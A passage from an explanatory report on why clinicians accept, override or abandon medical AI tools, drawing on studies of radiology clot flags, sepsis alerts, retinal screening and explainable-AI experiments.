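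Some of this spread is probably chance, because many of the radiologists read very few of these scans. The 44 with the lowest volumes read only 300 scans between them, which at the average rate would include about 32 flags, fewer than one each. If every radiologist received four flags a year and had the same 12 per cent chance of rejecting each one, about 60 per cent of them would reject none and 7 per cent would reject at least half. The median rejection rate would be zero and the 95th percentile 50 per cent, similar to the real figures for year five.

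Differences between larger groups are less vulnerable to this problem. Women rejected 11.6 per cent of flags and men 18.0 per cent, though this was one of many comparisons and only just reached statistical significance. Experience made no clear difference. Radiologists more than 20 years out of medical school rejected 19.4 per cent and those six to ten years out rejected 12.8 per cent, but this gap could be due to chance.

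The researchers also measured engagement by how often a radiologist moved the pointer over the preview image before signing the report. They divided 153 radiologists into four groups.

| Engagement | Alerts the radiologist hovered over | Flags the radiologist rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 8.3% | 19.1% |
| Second quarter | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| Third quarter | 26.3% | 9.1% |
| Highest quarter | 44.5% | 19.2% |

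The least and most engaged groups rejected the same share of alerts. The researchers think the least engaged group was bypassing the alerts, while the most engaged group was examining the evidence closely enough to find the software's mistakes. If so, the override rate alone doesn't show whether professionals are engaging with a tool.

However, hovering is a crude measure. A radiologist can read the orange alert without touching the preview, then scroll through the scan to check for a clot. The log also recorded every hover as lasting one minute, so it does not distinguish a glance from a long look. And because the table compares radiologists' averages, it does not show whether they hovered over the flags they rejected.

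### What happened when patients came back

A second scan might show whether the radiologist or the software was right. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 had a second scan within 30 days. Where the radiologist had reported a clot on the first scan and the software had not, both found no clot on 54 per cent of the second scans. On another 31 per cent, the radiologist again reported a clot that the software did not flag. Where the software had flagged a clot on the first scan and the radiologist had rejected it, both found no clot on 65 per cent of the second scans and both found one on 31 per cent.

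These percentages come from very few patients. They are consistent with groups of 48 and 26, so the 31 per cent of rejected flags that were followed by an agreed clot would be eight people. The radiologist may have missed a clot in some of them, and others may have developed one after the first scan.

The 54 per cent also can't be counted as false alarms by the radiologists, because patients with a clot usually receive blood thinners, and a clot can dissolve within weeks. Even when the radiologist and the software had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one again on only 36 per cent of the second scans. Patients who return within a month are also unusual, since most people with a clear result have no reason to return.

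### Why did radiologists reject fewer flags?

Radiologists may have learned when the software was right, which is the most encouraging explanation. The most worrying is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when it is wrong. The researchers say their data fit either explanation. Three more ordinary explanations are also possible, and the published figures are relevant to all five.

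If the software produced fewer false flags over time, radiologists would have fewer to reject even if their attitudes stayed the same. The researchers say that the interface improved and the core functions stayed consistent, but they do not report accuracy by year. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT* reports that the sensitivity of another clot detector, used elsewhere, rose from 84.6 to 90.9 per cent between two periods of use, and its specificity from 94.3 to 96.7 per cent, but the samples were small enough for chance to explain the gains.

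The steady share of patients diagnosed with a clot is easier to explain if the software stopped making some of its false flags than if radiologists accepted more of them. If the software had flagged about 107 of every 1,000 scans throughout, radiologists would have rejected 32 of those flags in the first year and 13 by the second. Accepting those 19 extra flags would have raised the number of diagnoses by nearly a fifth, unless radiologists also reported fewer clots elsewhere. But the researchers saw no discernible change in the diagnosis rate, which was 10.1 per cent before the software and 10.3 per cent after. The monthly rate varied between 7 and 14 per cent, so a temporary shift could have gone unnoticed.

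The mix of radiologists reading these scans changed over the years. Judging from the totals, only 107 of the 187 who signed reports after the rollout had also done so before it. On average, those 187 read such scans in about 20 months of a period that lasted up to five years. Many of the people who rejected flags in 2019 had therefore probably stopped reading these scans by 2022, and sites with their own staff and habits had joined in the meantime. Tracking the same individuals from year to year would be the most direct way to find out whether anyone changed their mind, but the published figures don't include this.

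**Heavier workload.** The evidence does not point to workload as the main cause, although it doesn't measure how busy a radiologist was when a flag appeared. Radiologists in a hurry might accept a flag to save the time of arguing with it, and the average number of these scans per radiologist nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4 a month. But ten scans a month is a small part of a radiologist's work, and those who read the most of these scans rejected flags about as often as those who read the fewest. The rejection rate was also similar on weekdays and at weekends, and ranged only from 15.4 per cent on night shifts to 18.5 per cent on day shifts.

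If radiologists had learned the software's strengths, they would accept more of its correct flags and continue to reject the wrong ones. To test this, independent experts would have to re-read flagged scans from the first and later years without knowing the original radiologist's decision. It is also unclear how radiologists would have learned, since few patients had a second scan within a month. They may have learned by looking again at the flagged artery, as the lung readers at Urbanside did with their circles.

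If radiologists had become complacent and relied on the software for everything, they should also have found fewer of the clots it missed. The overall rate at which they reported unflagged clots hardly changed, which is the best evidence against a general loss of vigilance. This evidence is not conclusive, because the rate did fall for the median radiologist, and radiologists could become careless about accepting flags while still searching the other scans properly.

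The mortality figures are also inconclusive. One-year mortality was 11.7 per cent before the software and 11.8 per cent after, and the researchers describe mortality as roughly unchanged. Mortality within 30 days rose from 4.3 to 5.1 per cent, but the later period included the pandemic.

The study mainly discusses whether learning or automation bias explains the fall in disagreement. Better software and a changing mix of readers deserve more attention than they get, because either could reduce disagreement without any individual radiologist coming to trust the tool more.

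### Scepticism, then unease without the tool

People who work with these tools do describe changes in themselves and their colleagues. For *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, Khumalo and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 18 professionals in cancer care and one developer of medical AI. They heard that scepticism faded as people saw a tool's results. Some clinicians who had been anxious about using AI later became uneasy when it had not reviewed an examination. Dr V at Urbanside already felt this unease in 2019, when she scrolled through a scan several extra times because her software was down.

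A few participants had already seen automation bias in colleagues. One said that when the AI has pointed to something, some reviewers tend to "just buy the AI's decision". Another participant described radiologists who had been exposed to a tool but still resisted it, because nobody had told them about it early enough. Other institutions had accepted the same tool.

Trust also varies among radiologists in the same hospitals. Chupetlovska and colleagues interviewed 18 radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich, of whom 11 had a positive attitude to AI and five had mixed feelings. Ten said that colleagues' opinions affected their trust, so a few respected people may shape a department's view of a tool. Seven worried about becoming dependent on AI, usually in the future rather than now, whereas one expected to become more alert to catch its mistakes. The researchers interviewed each person only once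 and caution that their study cannot show how trust develops.

General trust in a tool may also poorly predict how professionals respond when they disagree with it. Only two of the 65 radiologists in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* said they trusted the software when it conflicted with their first impression, and only 12 thought false alarms were infrequent enough to be acceptable. The radiologists used the tool in their daily work, and its errors had given them reason to stay sceptical.

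### What happens when the AI is switched off?

If people search less carefully once they have software to help them, they may find less when it is off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tested this at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. In colonoscopies without AI, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients during the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4 per cent during three months of routine use. However, the study had no comparison centres and no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and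 the number of procedures nearly doubled. These later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of them, a lower rate than before the software arrived.

A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with detection software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3 per cent of patients before they used the software and 27.2 per cent after they stopped, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the Polish doctors' detection fell, they were still using AI on other days, so the two results would be compatible if using AI does reduce skill but the effect wears off once the software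 is gone.

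## When clinicians stop using a tool, is opacity or workflow the cause?

Clinicians can stop using an AI tool while it is still switched on, by skipping its results or signing the report before the results arrive. One explanation is that they cannot find out why the tool gave its answer (opacity in use). Another is that extra steps, delays, technical failures or poor fit with existing routines make the tool hard to use (workflow friction).

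If opacity is the main reason clinicians stop using a tool, they should abandon equally opaque tools at about the same rate, and a tool whose logic they can read less often. The same opaque tool can stay in use in one hospital and be dropped in another if the main cause is workflow problems, and use should recover once the hospital removes the extra steps, delays and failures.

The recovery test can miss cases where friction was the cause, because clinicians who lost faith in a tool during a bad first month may not return when it gets faster. False alarms also complicate the comparison. They are errors, so they fit neither explanation, but checking them takes time.

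### Rejected photographs in Thai eye clinics

Thailand has about 200 retinal specialists for around 4.5 million patients with diabetes. These patients need screening for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage that can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how this worked before AI. Nurses emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks, and usually heard back one to two weeks later. Some sent worrying images by instant message and occasionally got an answer within hours, but it usually took days.

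Google equipped 11 clinics with a deep-learning system that could, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) puts the system's accuracy at more than 90 per cent. Over eight months, Beede and colleagues regularly visited the clinics to interview nurses and watch them screen patients.

The biggest problem was that the software rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' photographs as too poor to assess. Its developers had trained it on high-quality images and set it to reject anything below a certain standard, but the nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean losing a day's work. This frustrated the nurses, especially when they believed the picture showed no disease, and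 they sometimes spent time retaking or editing rejected photographs.

The system also had to upload each image, and several clinics had slow internet. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

Opacity explains little of this. The nurses evidently knew that image quality was the problem, because they retook and edited the pictures, but patients still had to make the journey.

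The nurses also had reasons to want the tool. Most felt able to recognise an abnormal eye but did not know how to grade its severity, and they hoped to learn from the software. Several said that doctors dismissed their assessments ("They don't believe us," one complained), and these nurses expected the AI results to support their judgement. They could use the results this way without an explanation of how the software worked.

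The project team responded by having eye specialists review rejected images alongside the patient's medical records, so that a poor photograph no longer led automatically to a referral (Beede, 2020). In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede, a user-experience researcher at Google, says this reduced unnecessary travel and missed work, but she gives no figures on whether nurses used the tool more willingly afterwards.

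The Thai fieldwork therefore suggests that friction caused the nurses' complaints. It is weaker evidence about why people abandon tools, because the nurses were in a supervised study and kept screening. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later study in a national screening programme, suggests that accuracy was not the obstacle. The software's positive calls were right 79.2 per cent of the time, against 75.6 per cent for retina specialists. The researchers still warned that any large programme would have to account for workflows and local conditions.

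### The nurses who had to explain Sepsis Watch

Sepsis is a dangerous inflammatory response to infection that can cause organ failure. At Duke University's hospital in North Carolina, about one in five admitted patients developed it, and about one in ten of those died during their stay. An earlier computer alert had not helped. It produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86 per cent of its notifications.

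In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe the replacement, Sepsis Watch, which they developed between 2016 and 2019. Its deep-learning model calculates a risk score every hour from the patient's electronic record. The team made no deliberate effort to explain the scores, and staff were told in an information sheet that the model gave no rationale for them.

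Instead, the team focused on who would receive the alerts. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team monitored the scores on an iPad and phoned the emergency doctor about each high-risk patient. The doctor, who never saw the app, decided whether the patient needed treatment for sepsis. If so, the nurse tracked the treatment until it was complete. Local clinicians had told the team that most failures in sepsis care came from poor follow-up, so tracking mattered at least as much as detection.

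At the high-risk threshold, the model's positive predictive value was 20 per cent, so about four of every five high-risk flags were false alarms. The nurse's phone calls spared doctors the repeated pop-ups that had made the earlier alert unbearable, though they did not remove the false alarms.

Opacity still caused trouble. Wired's *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that some doctors were indifferent to the nurses' warnings or suspicious of them. When doctors asked why the software had flagged a patient, Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, had no good answer "because it's based on an algorithm".

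In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins (2020) call the work nurses did to fit the software into the hospital "repair". The software had disrupted the usual flow of information and the balance of power between nurses and doctors. According to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, the nurses used their knowledge of the emergency team's schedules to mend these relationships. Sendak and colleagues add that the nurses learned to put the scores in context. A doctor who wanted a score explained could therefore get some context from a nurse, but not an account of how the model produced it.

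The developers also built trust in ways that did not depend on explaining each score. They tested the model on local data and presented its successes and failures at staff meetings. They registered a clinical trial in advance, appointed an outside board to oversee safety, and discussed switching the system off if it did not improve care. Sendak and colleagues compare the model to a blood test, which doctors rely on without knowing exactly how the laboratory produces the result. They add that experts often disagree about whether a patient has sepsis, so it is hard to say what a good explanation would contain.

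The comparison with blood tests has limits, because regulators check that laboratory tests are reliable, whereas Duke had to do much of this checking itself and then keep monitoring the model's performance for changes.

Wired reports that Duke's hospital kept using Sepsis Watch, which suggests that opacity alone is not enough to make clinicians abandon a tool. Opacity can still create a burden, which at Duke fell largely on the nurses. A hospital that installed the same software without those nurses might have had a very different result. An anthropologist with separate funding gathered the evidence through more than 30 hours of observation and 27 interviews, but the article's conclusions are those of a team assessing its own product.

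### TREWS replaces a rule that staff could read

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) also looks for sepsis, but sends its alerts to clinicians through the electronic record. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses between October 2018 and April 2019. All of them used TREWS at a 285-bed community hospital in the northeastern United States.

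The hospital's previous alert followed a written rule that anyone could look up. It fired when a patient met at least two criteria for body-wide inflammation and one for organ dysfunction. Clinicians still disliked it because it was often wrong and kept firing for the same patient. One doctor called it "irritating" because a prompt for another blood test appeared every time the chart was opened, even after the doctor had ruled out sepsis.

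All 20 clinicians compared TREWS favourably with the old alert, although none fully understood the machine learning behind it. Some wrongly believed that it checked measurements against fixed thresholds, as the old alert had. A simple version of the opacity hypothesis would predict the opposite preference, because the old alert used a readable rule. The comparison shows that a readable rule was not enough to make clinicians prefer an alert that wasted their time, but it does not show that opacity is harmless, because TREWS was also more reliable.

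TREWS partly explained its risk scores on a page that listed the measurements in the model and starred those that had most influenced the patient's score. But clinicians had little time to explore this feature, and they did not think understanding the model's logic in an individual case would change their decisions. They learned when to trust TREWS by watching how it behaved with different patients, listening to colleagues, and asking whether researchers had tested it on patients like theirs.

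The developers had also made the alerts easier to check. After feedback from clinicians, they set TREWS to wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before sending an alert, so a doctor who doubted it could look for symptoms at the bedside. Waiting reduced the advance warning that a predictive model might provide.

Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS generated 31,591 alerts, and clinicians recorded an evaluation for 89 per cent of them, 53 per cent within an hour. Henry and colleagues report that with most such systems, either users respond to only 6 to 45 per cent of alerts or the hospital needs dedicated staff to handle them, as Duke did.

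Clinicians could evaluate an alert by confirming sepsis, dismissing the alert or pausing it, so the 89 per cent measures how often they responded, not how often they agreed. They kept responding even though they confirmed sepsis in only 38 per cent of the alerts they evaluated.

Of these cases, TREWS most strongly supports friction as the cause, though the interviews probably make the system look more popular than it was. Henry and colleagues recruited clinicians who had used it for at least six months, so they were unlikely to include anyone who had given up early. The research team also included developers of the system.

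### The same software in five English hospitals

In *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026) studied one tool in five radiology departments, which makes it easier to separate the effects of the software from those of the workplace. Between September 2022 and January 2024, they conducted 34 interviews with hospital staff, some before the tool arrived and some after.

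The software checked chest X-rays ordered by family doctors for signs of lung cancer. It marked the suspicious region, labelled the finding and moved abnormal X-rays up the queue so that patients could have a CT scan on the same day where possible. The hospitals were taking part in a randomised trial that switched this prioritisation on for some weeks and off for others. Staff could see the AI result throughout.

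The tool's value depended heavily on where each hospital's delays were. One urban teaching hospital took patients without an appointment, already offered same-day CT scans, and had 13 radiographers who could report on X-rays. Its staff expected little benefit from the software but thought it might help a department with fewer people. Another hospital was short of CT capacity. A radiologist there compared speeding up X-ray reports to squeezing a balloon, because giving one patient a same-day CT scan would delay another patient's.

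These differences support the workflow hypothesis, since the software was equally opaque at every site. They also show that a smooth installation does not make a tool useful. An IT specialist at the teaching hospital, where the tool had least to offer, described the installation as fairly smooth and no more troublesome than most IT projects.

Staff did complain about the results themselves. They worried that the software marked too many abnormalities, which could lead to unnecessary CT scans, and said it ignored the patient's age, history and earlier X-rays. One radiologist summed up its contribution as "there's a blob there". An explanation might have helped with some of these marks, but the software would still have lacked the patient's history because it only had the X-ray.

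People sometimes followed the tool despite distrusting it. Radiographers tended to go along with an abnormal flag even when they suspected it was false, because they would be responsible for a missed cancer.

### Brisbane before, during and after the rollout

A study at a hospital in Brisbane, Australia, comes closest to testing whether clinicians resume using a tool when it becomes easier to use. In *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) interviewed radiologists and radiographers in the year before the hospital introduced a commercial tool for chest CT scans, during the eight-week rollout, and over the following year. Four radiologists had tried the tool in 2021 and liked it.

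Before the rollout, staff expected the tool to save time, and one trainee thought it would be "almost negligent not to look at it". The rollout disappointed them. The tool added extra sets of images and tables to each scan, and several people said they had received no proper training. Some radiographers did not know the hospital was introducing it. A trainee who had seen the output said, "It just gives you pictures with circles," and was unsure what they were for.

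Radiologists were still having trouble a year later. One consultant held back reports for several hours in case more AI results arrived after signing. Another found that the software had circled faeces in the bowel. Different scanners produced the images in different orders, and sometimes the AI results were missing. Some radiologists used the tool as a final check on complicated scans, but others had stopped paying attention to it. A consultant who usually ignored it said, "It slows you down because you have to verify each little dot."

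Naicker and colleagues counted the barriers and benefits that came up in the interviews:

| | Before | Rollout | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 16 | 9 | 18 |
| Barriers | 56 | 55 | 82 |
| Technological barriers | 12 | 31 | 41 |
| Benefits and other enablers | 18 | 14 | 33 |

The number of interviews doubled, so the totals can overstate how much worse things became after the rollout. Per interview, there were 3.5 barriers before the rollout, 6.1 during it and 4.6 after, compared with 1.1, 1.6 and 1.8 enablers. This rough adjustment suggests that the rollout was the worst period and that things then improved somewhat, though barriers still outnumbered enablers.

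Naicker and colleagues conclude that early mistrust persisted even after the tool's performance improved, which would mean that removing friction was not enough to restore use. But they also report that problems with accuracy, reliability and speed remained unresolved a year later, even though the hospital had fixed some of the connections between its computer systems. Because the tool had only partly improved, some radiologists' continued avoidance of it does not refute the friction hypothesis. Only nine participants gave more than one interview, and the researchers treated every interview as separate, so it is hard to tell whether individuals had changed their minds.

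The researchers also call interpretability a prerequisite for lasting adoption. Most of the complaints they quote are about false marks, clutter and delay, so the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for fixing the workflow. Still, opacity contributed to the problem described by the radiologist who had to verify every dot.

### How opacity turns into friction

Checking an unexplained circle interrupted Urbanside's hurried breast radiologists, though it may be a useful second look for a radiologist with plenty of time.

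Suppose that one mark in 20 shows a radiologist something they had missed, and that each mark takes 30 seconds to check. The radiologist then spends ten minutes checking marks for every useful discovery. An explanation that cut each check to 15 seconds would reduce this to five minutes. So would better software that made one mark in ten useful, even if each check still took 30 seconds.

Opacity and false alarms therefore make each other worse. Radiologists don't much mind unexplained marks that are nearly always right, and a false mark does little harm if they can see at once why it is false. A tool that makes many false marks and doesn't explain them takes up the most time, and the radiologists with the least time will give up on it first.

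But explanations also take time to read. Busy clinicians rarely explored the starred measurements in TREWS, and even fewer would probably have read a longer list. In *It depends*, Zając, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tried prototypes of a chest X-ray tool with 13 radiologists in Denmark and Kenya. They concluded that designers should fit explanations to the setting, including the user's expertise and situation. Experiments are needed to test whether explanations save more time than they take to read.

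Hospitals can also make an opaque result easier to use without explaining how the model reached it. At Duke, a nurse handled the alerts before they reached a doctor. The TREWS developers delayed each alert until there was something to check at the bedside. In Thailand, specialists looked at rejected photographs so that patients did not have to travel unnecessarily.

More time would not always help. Urbanside's bone-age readers, for example, had nothing left to check. Opacity is a problem in its own right when the user has no other evidence to consult. Clinicians using the sepsis tools could examine the patient, which may be one reason they tolerated the missing explanations so well.

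### Can clinicians say why they stopped?

Most of this evidence relies on interviews, and the reasons people give are not always the causes of what they do. A radiologist who has stopped using a tool might call it slow, unreliable or impossible to understand. All three could be true, and the one mentioned may just be the easiest to notice.

Clinicians seem to ask for explanations more often before they have used a tool. In *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, hospital staff who were about to get a sepsis alert tool said they wanted to learn how developers had built the model and which factors went into its predictions. TREWS users had a list of such factors on the screen but little time to look at it. These were different people at different hospitals, so we can't conclude that experience changed their minds, but asking for a feature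 clearly doesn't mean clinicians will use it.

Some TREWS users thought they understood the system when they did not. This false confidence may partly explain their lack of interest in explanations, and they might have worried more about opacity if they had known how the model worked.

It is also easier to tell a researcher that software is slow than to admit feeling threatened by it or not knowing how to use it. Naicker and colleagues acknowledge that people in a department-wide project may have said what they thought was expected of them.

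It helps to set the reasons people gave beside what they did, and to ask how the researchers knew.

| Deployment | Reasons users gave | What users did | Evidence of what they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai eye clinics | Rejected images, needless referrals, slow uploads | Retook or edited images and carried on screening | Observation and interviews |
| Sepsis Watch | Doctors wanted to know why a patient was flagged | Nurses supplied context, and the hospital kept the tool | Observation, interviews and usage data |
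| TREWS | More reliable than the old alert | Evaluated 89% of alerts | System records |
| English hospitals | Too many marks, little benefit where reporting was already fast | Some followed flags they doubted | Interviews |
| Brisbane | False marks, clutter, late results | Some used the tool as a final check, others ignored it | Interviews |

Workflow friction explains more of the differences between cases than opacity does, particularly because two unexplained sepsis tools stayed in use. But Brisbane is the only case in the table where people describe ignoring a tool altogether, and no researcher there observed this or checked usage logs. The evidence of behaviour is best in the cases where the tool stayed in use.

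A more convincing study would record use before and after a hospital removed a specific delay without changing the software's accuracy or explanations. It would also include people who had dropped the tool. Stavropoulou and colleagues wanted to interview staff at two English hospitals that had planned to install the lung tool and then decided against it, but their ethics approval covered only the hospitals that had gone ahead.

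## Do explanations keep experts from dismissing a tool?

The claim that experts dismiss AI tools because the tools give no reasons combines several smaller claims. Without a reason, an expert can't relate the result to their own reasoning. A conflicting result that they can't make sense of leaves them less certain than before. They are short of time, so they set the result aside, and after enough such cases they stop examining the results at all. If all this is right, adding explanations should keep experts from dismissing the tool by letting them relate its results to their own reasoning.

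### Testing the links at Urbanside

The three Urbanside departments, which used equally opaque tools in 2019, provide some support for the first link. Dr K, a breast radiologist, said a marked area "looks just like the tissue over here, which is perfectly normal", and she had no idea what the software had responded to. The lung radiologists' results also came without explanations, but they related the software's circles to their own reasoning by going back to the CT images.

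The second link holds only when the expert and the tool disagree. Lebovitz and colleagues report that conflicting results made radiologists in all three departments less certain. But when the lung software found no nodules, Dr F said it "puts a big smile on my face". That result came with no more explanation than the others.

The last step in this argument is the weakest, because uncertainty is as good a reason to check a result as to ignore it. The lung radiologists did check, despite their own heavy workload.

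Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that explanations should make experts better able to engage with a tool, but not necessarily more willing to do so. Understanding an explanation takes time, and hospitals generally expect AI to save time.

### The heat map that Urbanside did not install

Urbanside's pediatric radiologists probably had the most to gain from an explanation, because they had little else to check. Lebovitz and colleagues learned from published research that the bone-age algorithm could produce a heat map, but the hospital had not installed this feature.

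A heat map might have shown Dr D and Dr A whether the software was relying on the wrist bones. Dr D trusted those bones less, so a highlighted wrist would have given her a reason to reject the result. If the map had highlighted the fingers instead, she still would not have known why the software's estimate was higher than hers. Neither result would have explained how the software could give an age in months.

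So the heat map might have led Dr D to override the software just as often, but for better reasons. A hospital that measured success by how often doctors followed the tool would see no improvement, even if its radiologists had started to examine the results properly.

### Experts say they want explanations

Clinicians clearly say they prefer tools that provide explanations. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026) worked with ten radiologists from eight UK institutions, who assessed how far lung cancer had spread. They used scans that combine CT with a radioactive tracer that collects in active tissue.

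Each radiologist staged three patients. For each patient, they gave their own answer, then saw an AI recommendation, and then saw an explanation of it. They could change their answer after seeing the recommendation and again after the explanation. The explanation was a heat map for one patient, a plot of broader concepts the AI had supposedly learned for another, and a decision tree for the third. A consultant radiologist, not a real AI, had prepared the recommendations and explanations from genuine reports, and the researchers altered one recommendation for each participant.

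All ten radiologists said they would be more likely to adopt a tool with the heat map than one with no explanation. Nine said the same of the concept plot and eight of the decision tree. Most ranked the heat map first because it was easy to use, although they found it gave too little information to justify a cancer stage. The decision tree gave them more information but took more effort to read.

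These ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because all ten participants co-authored the article and none of them worked through a separate set of cases without explanations. The article reports that every type of explanation was significantly useful, but the test compared the ratings with the lowest score on the scale, so no rating could have counted against that finding.

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, found similar enthusiasm among 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist in Germany. They showed them a prototype that would warn doctors when a patient's heart failure was about to get worse. All 15 saw the same patient's risk score with three different explanations:

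- a bar chart of how much each blood value had contributed to the score
- a table of "what-if" values that would have changed the prediction
- a short rule based on two blood values

All 15 participants thought explanations made the tool more valuable, and 12 ranked the bar chart first. The table was harder to read, and six people mistook its rows for measurements taken over time. Many found the rule too simple.

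The clinicians liked the bar chart partly because it fitted their clinical experience. Ten of them said this, and one remarked, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." Such a match could also count against an explanation, as when the internist said of the rule, "I already knew that."

Dismissal becomes a problem when a result seems wrong, but these interviews used a single patient whose result most of the clinicians found plausible. They also can't show whether a cardiologist would open the bar chart on a busy day, and users of the TREWS sepsis alert gave little attention to a similar list.

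Haas and colleagues cite a study of sepsis treatment that did compare AI advice with and without explanations. Clinicians found the AI more useful and said it gave them more confidence when they could see the factors behind its recommendations. The evidence that explanations make clinicians more willing to use AI is fairly consistent, but it comes from studies outside everyday practice.

### Confidence rises more clearly than accuracy

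A clinician can like an explanation without acting on it. In the PET-CT study, which covered about 30 cases, the radiologists changed a patient's stage only once after seeing an explanation. Baskerville and colleagues suggest that the sessions may have been too short to build trust, or that the radiologists could often tell from the recommendation alone which lesions the AI had counted.

Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested a system called AICare with 16 people in Chinese hospitals, mostly doctors. It predicts whether a dialysis patient will die within a year, or whether a woman expecting twins or more will give birth early. The screen shows how the risk has changed from visit to visit, which factors drove it, and a summary written by a language model. Each participant assessed five past patients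 with AICare and five using only the medical record.

With AICare, participants' average rating of their mental workload fell from 47.5 to 41.6 out of 100, and their confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5. The researchers compared accuracy for only eight participants, all from one hospital, who made 29 correct assessments out of 40 with AICare (72.5 per cent) and 25 out of 40 without it (62.5 per cent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance, so there is no clear evidence that participants became more accurate as well as more confident.

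The comparison was also between explained AI and no AI, so it can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions. Recordings of 12 participants suggest that senior and junior clinicians used the explanations differently. The nine seniors inspected points on the risk curve about three and a half times as often as the three juniors. Zhu and colleagues think the seniors were testing the system's logic, while the juniors used its summary to organise their own analysis.

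Two other experiments tested the same advice with and without explanations, and their results differed. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were 82.5 per cent accurate alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

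*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) found that explanations made more difference. Clinicians' accuracy improved little when they were given recommended insulin doses without explanations, but significantly when the doses came with reasonable explanations. The paper suggests that doctors may be unwilling to accept help from a "black-box" tool, which is consistent with the chain.

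The difference may come from what else the clinicians could check. A neurosurgeon can look for the abnormality on the MRI, so a heat map adds little. A recommended insulin dose, like a bone age, is only a number and doesn't point the doctor to anything specific to check. Two experiments on such different tasks can't confirm this, but it fits the contrast between Urbanside's lung and bone-age readers.

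### Explanations of wrong advice

A useful explanation should also help an expert reject a bad result. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes a 2024 experiment in which 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The advice came with either a box around the suspicious area or similar images from earlier cases. The table shows how often the physicians made the correct diagnosis.

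| Explanation | Advice was right | Advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Box on the X-ray | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Similar earlier cases | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Physicians also spent less time considering the advice when it came with a box. On these figures, boxes would lead to more correct diagnoses overall if the AI was right more than a quarter of the time.

But neither kind of explanation protected physicians much against wrong advice, since they misdiagnosed about three-quarters of the cases where the advice was wrong. A box can draw attention to a real shadow on the lung without showing whether it is pneumonia. RSNA doesn't describe a group that received the advice without an explanation, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations made the errors worse.

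Haas and colleagues cite another experiment that did include unexplained advice. Radiologists with heat maps were more accurate overall than those using a black-box system, but they overruled the AI's mistakes less often. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls this the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation makes people trust advice they should reject.

Explanations can also make people reject advice faster. One chief physician distrusted AICare because it gave priority to cystatin C, a blood marker of kidney function, and conventional knowledge gave her no reason to do so. But another doctor, who usually concentrated on albumin and potassium, said the system's emphasis on sodium and parathyroid hormone "opened up my thinking". A surprising reason may be a discovery or a mistake, and the doctor may need to check sources outside the tool to find out which. The second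 doctor said she would turn to the medical literature.

Different explanation methods may give different reasons for the same prediction. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), a study of Australian critical care, examines how clinicians respond when this happens.

Good explanations can also make a tool less popular. When an explanation correctly revealed a fault in the AI's logic, radiologists in the PET-CT study often blamed the explanation. This happened most with the concept plot, which was also their least favourite explanation. Their reaction would count as a failure in a survey of willingness to use the tool, even though the explanation had helped them find an error.

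### Is a good record enough?

Explanations might be worth having even if they don't make doctors use a tool more. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, argue that transparent AI lets doctors assess the reasons for a recommendation and decide whether to change their own judgment. In one of their examples, a doctor plans one treatment and the AI recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. The doctor looks into it, finds a genetic risk she had overlooked, and changes her mind. The patient gets better treatment, and the doctor learns something she can use again.

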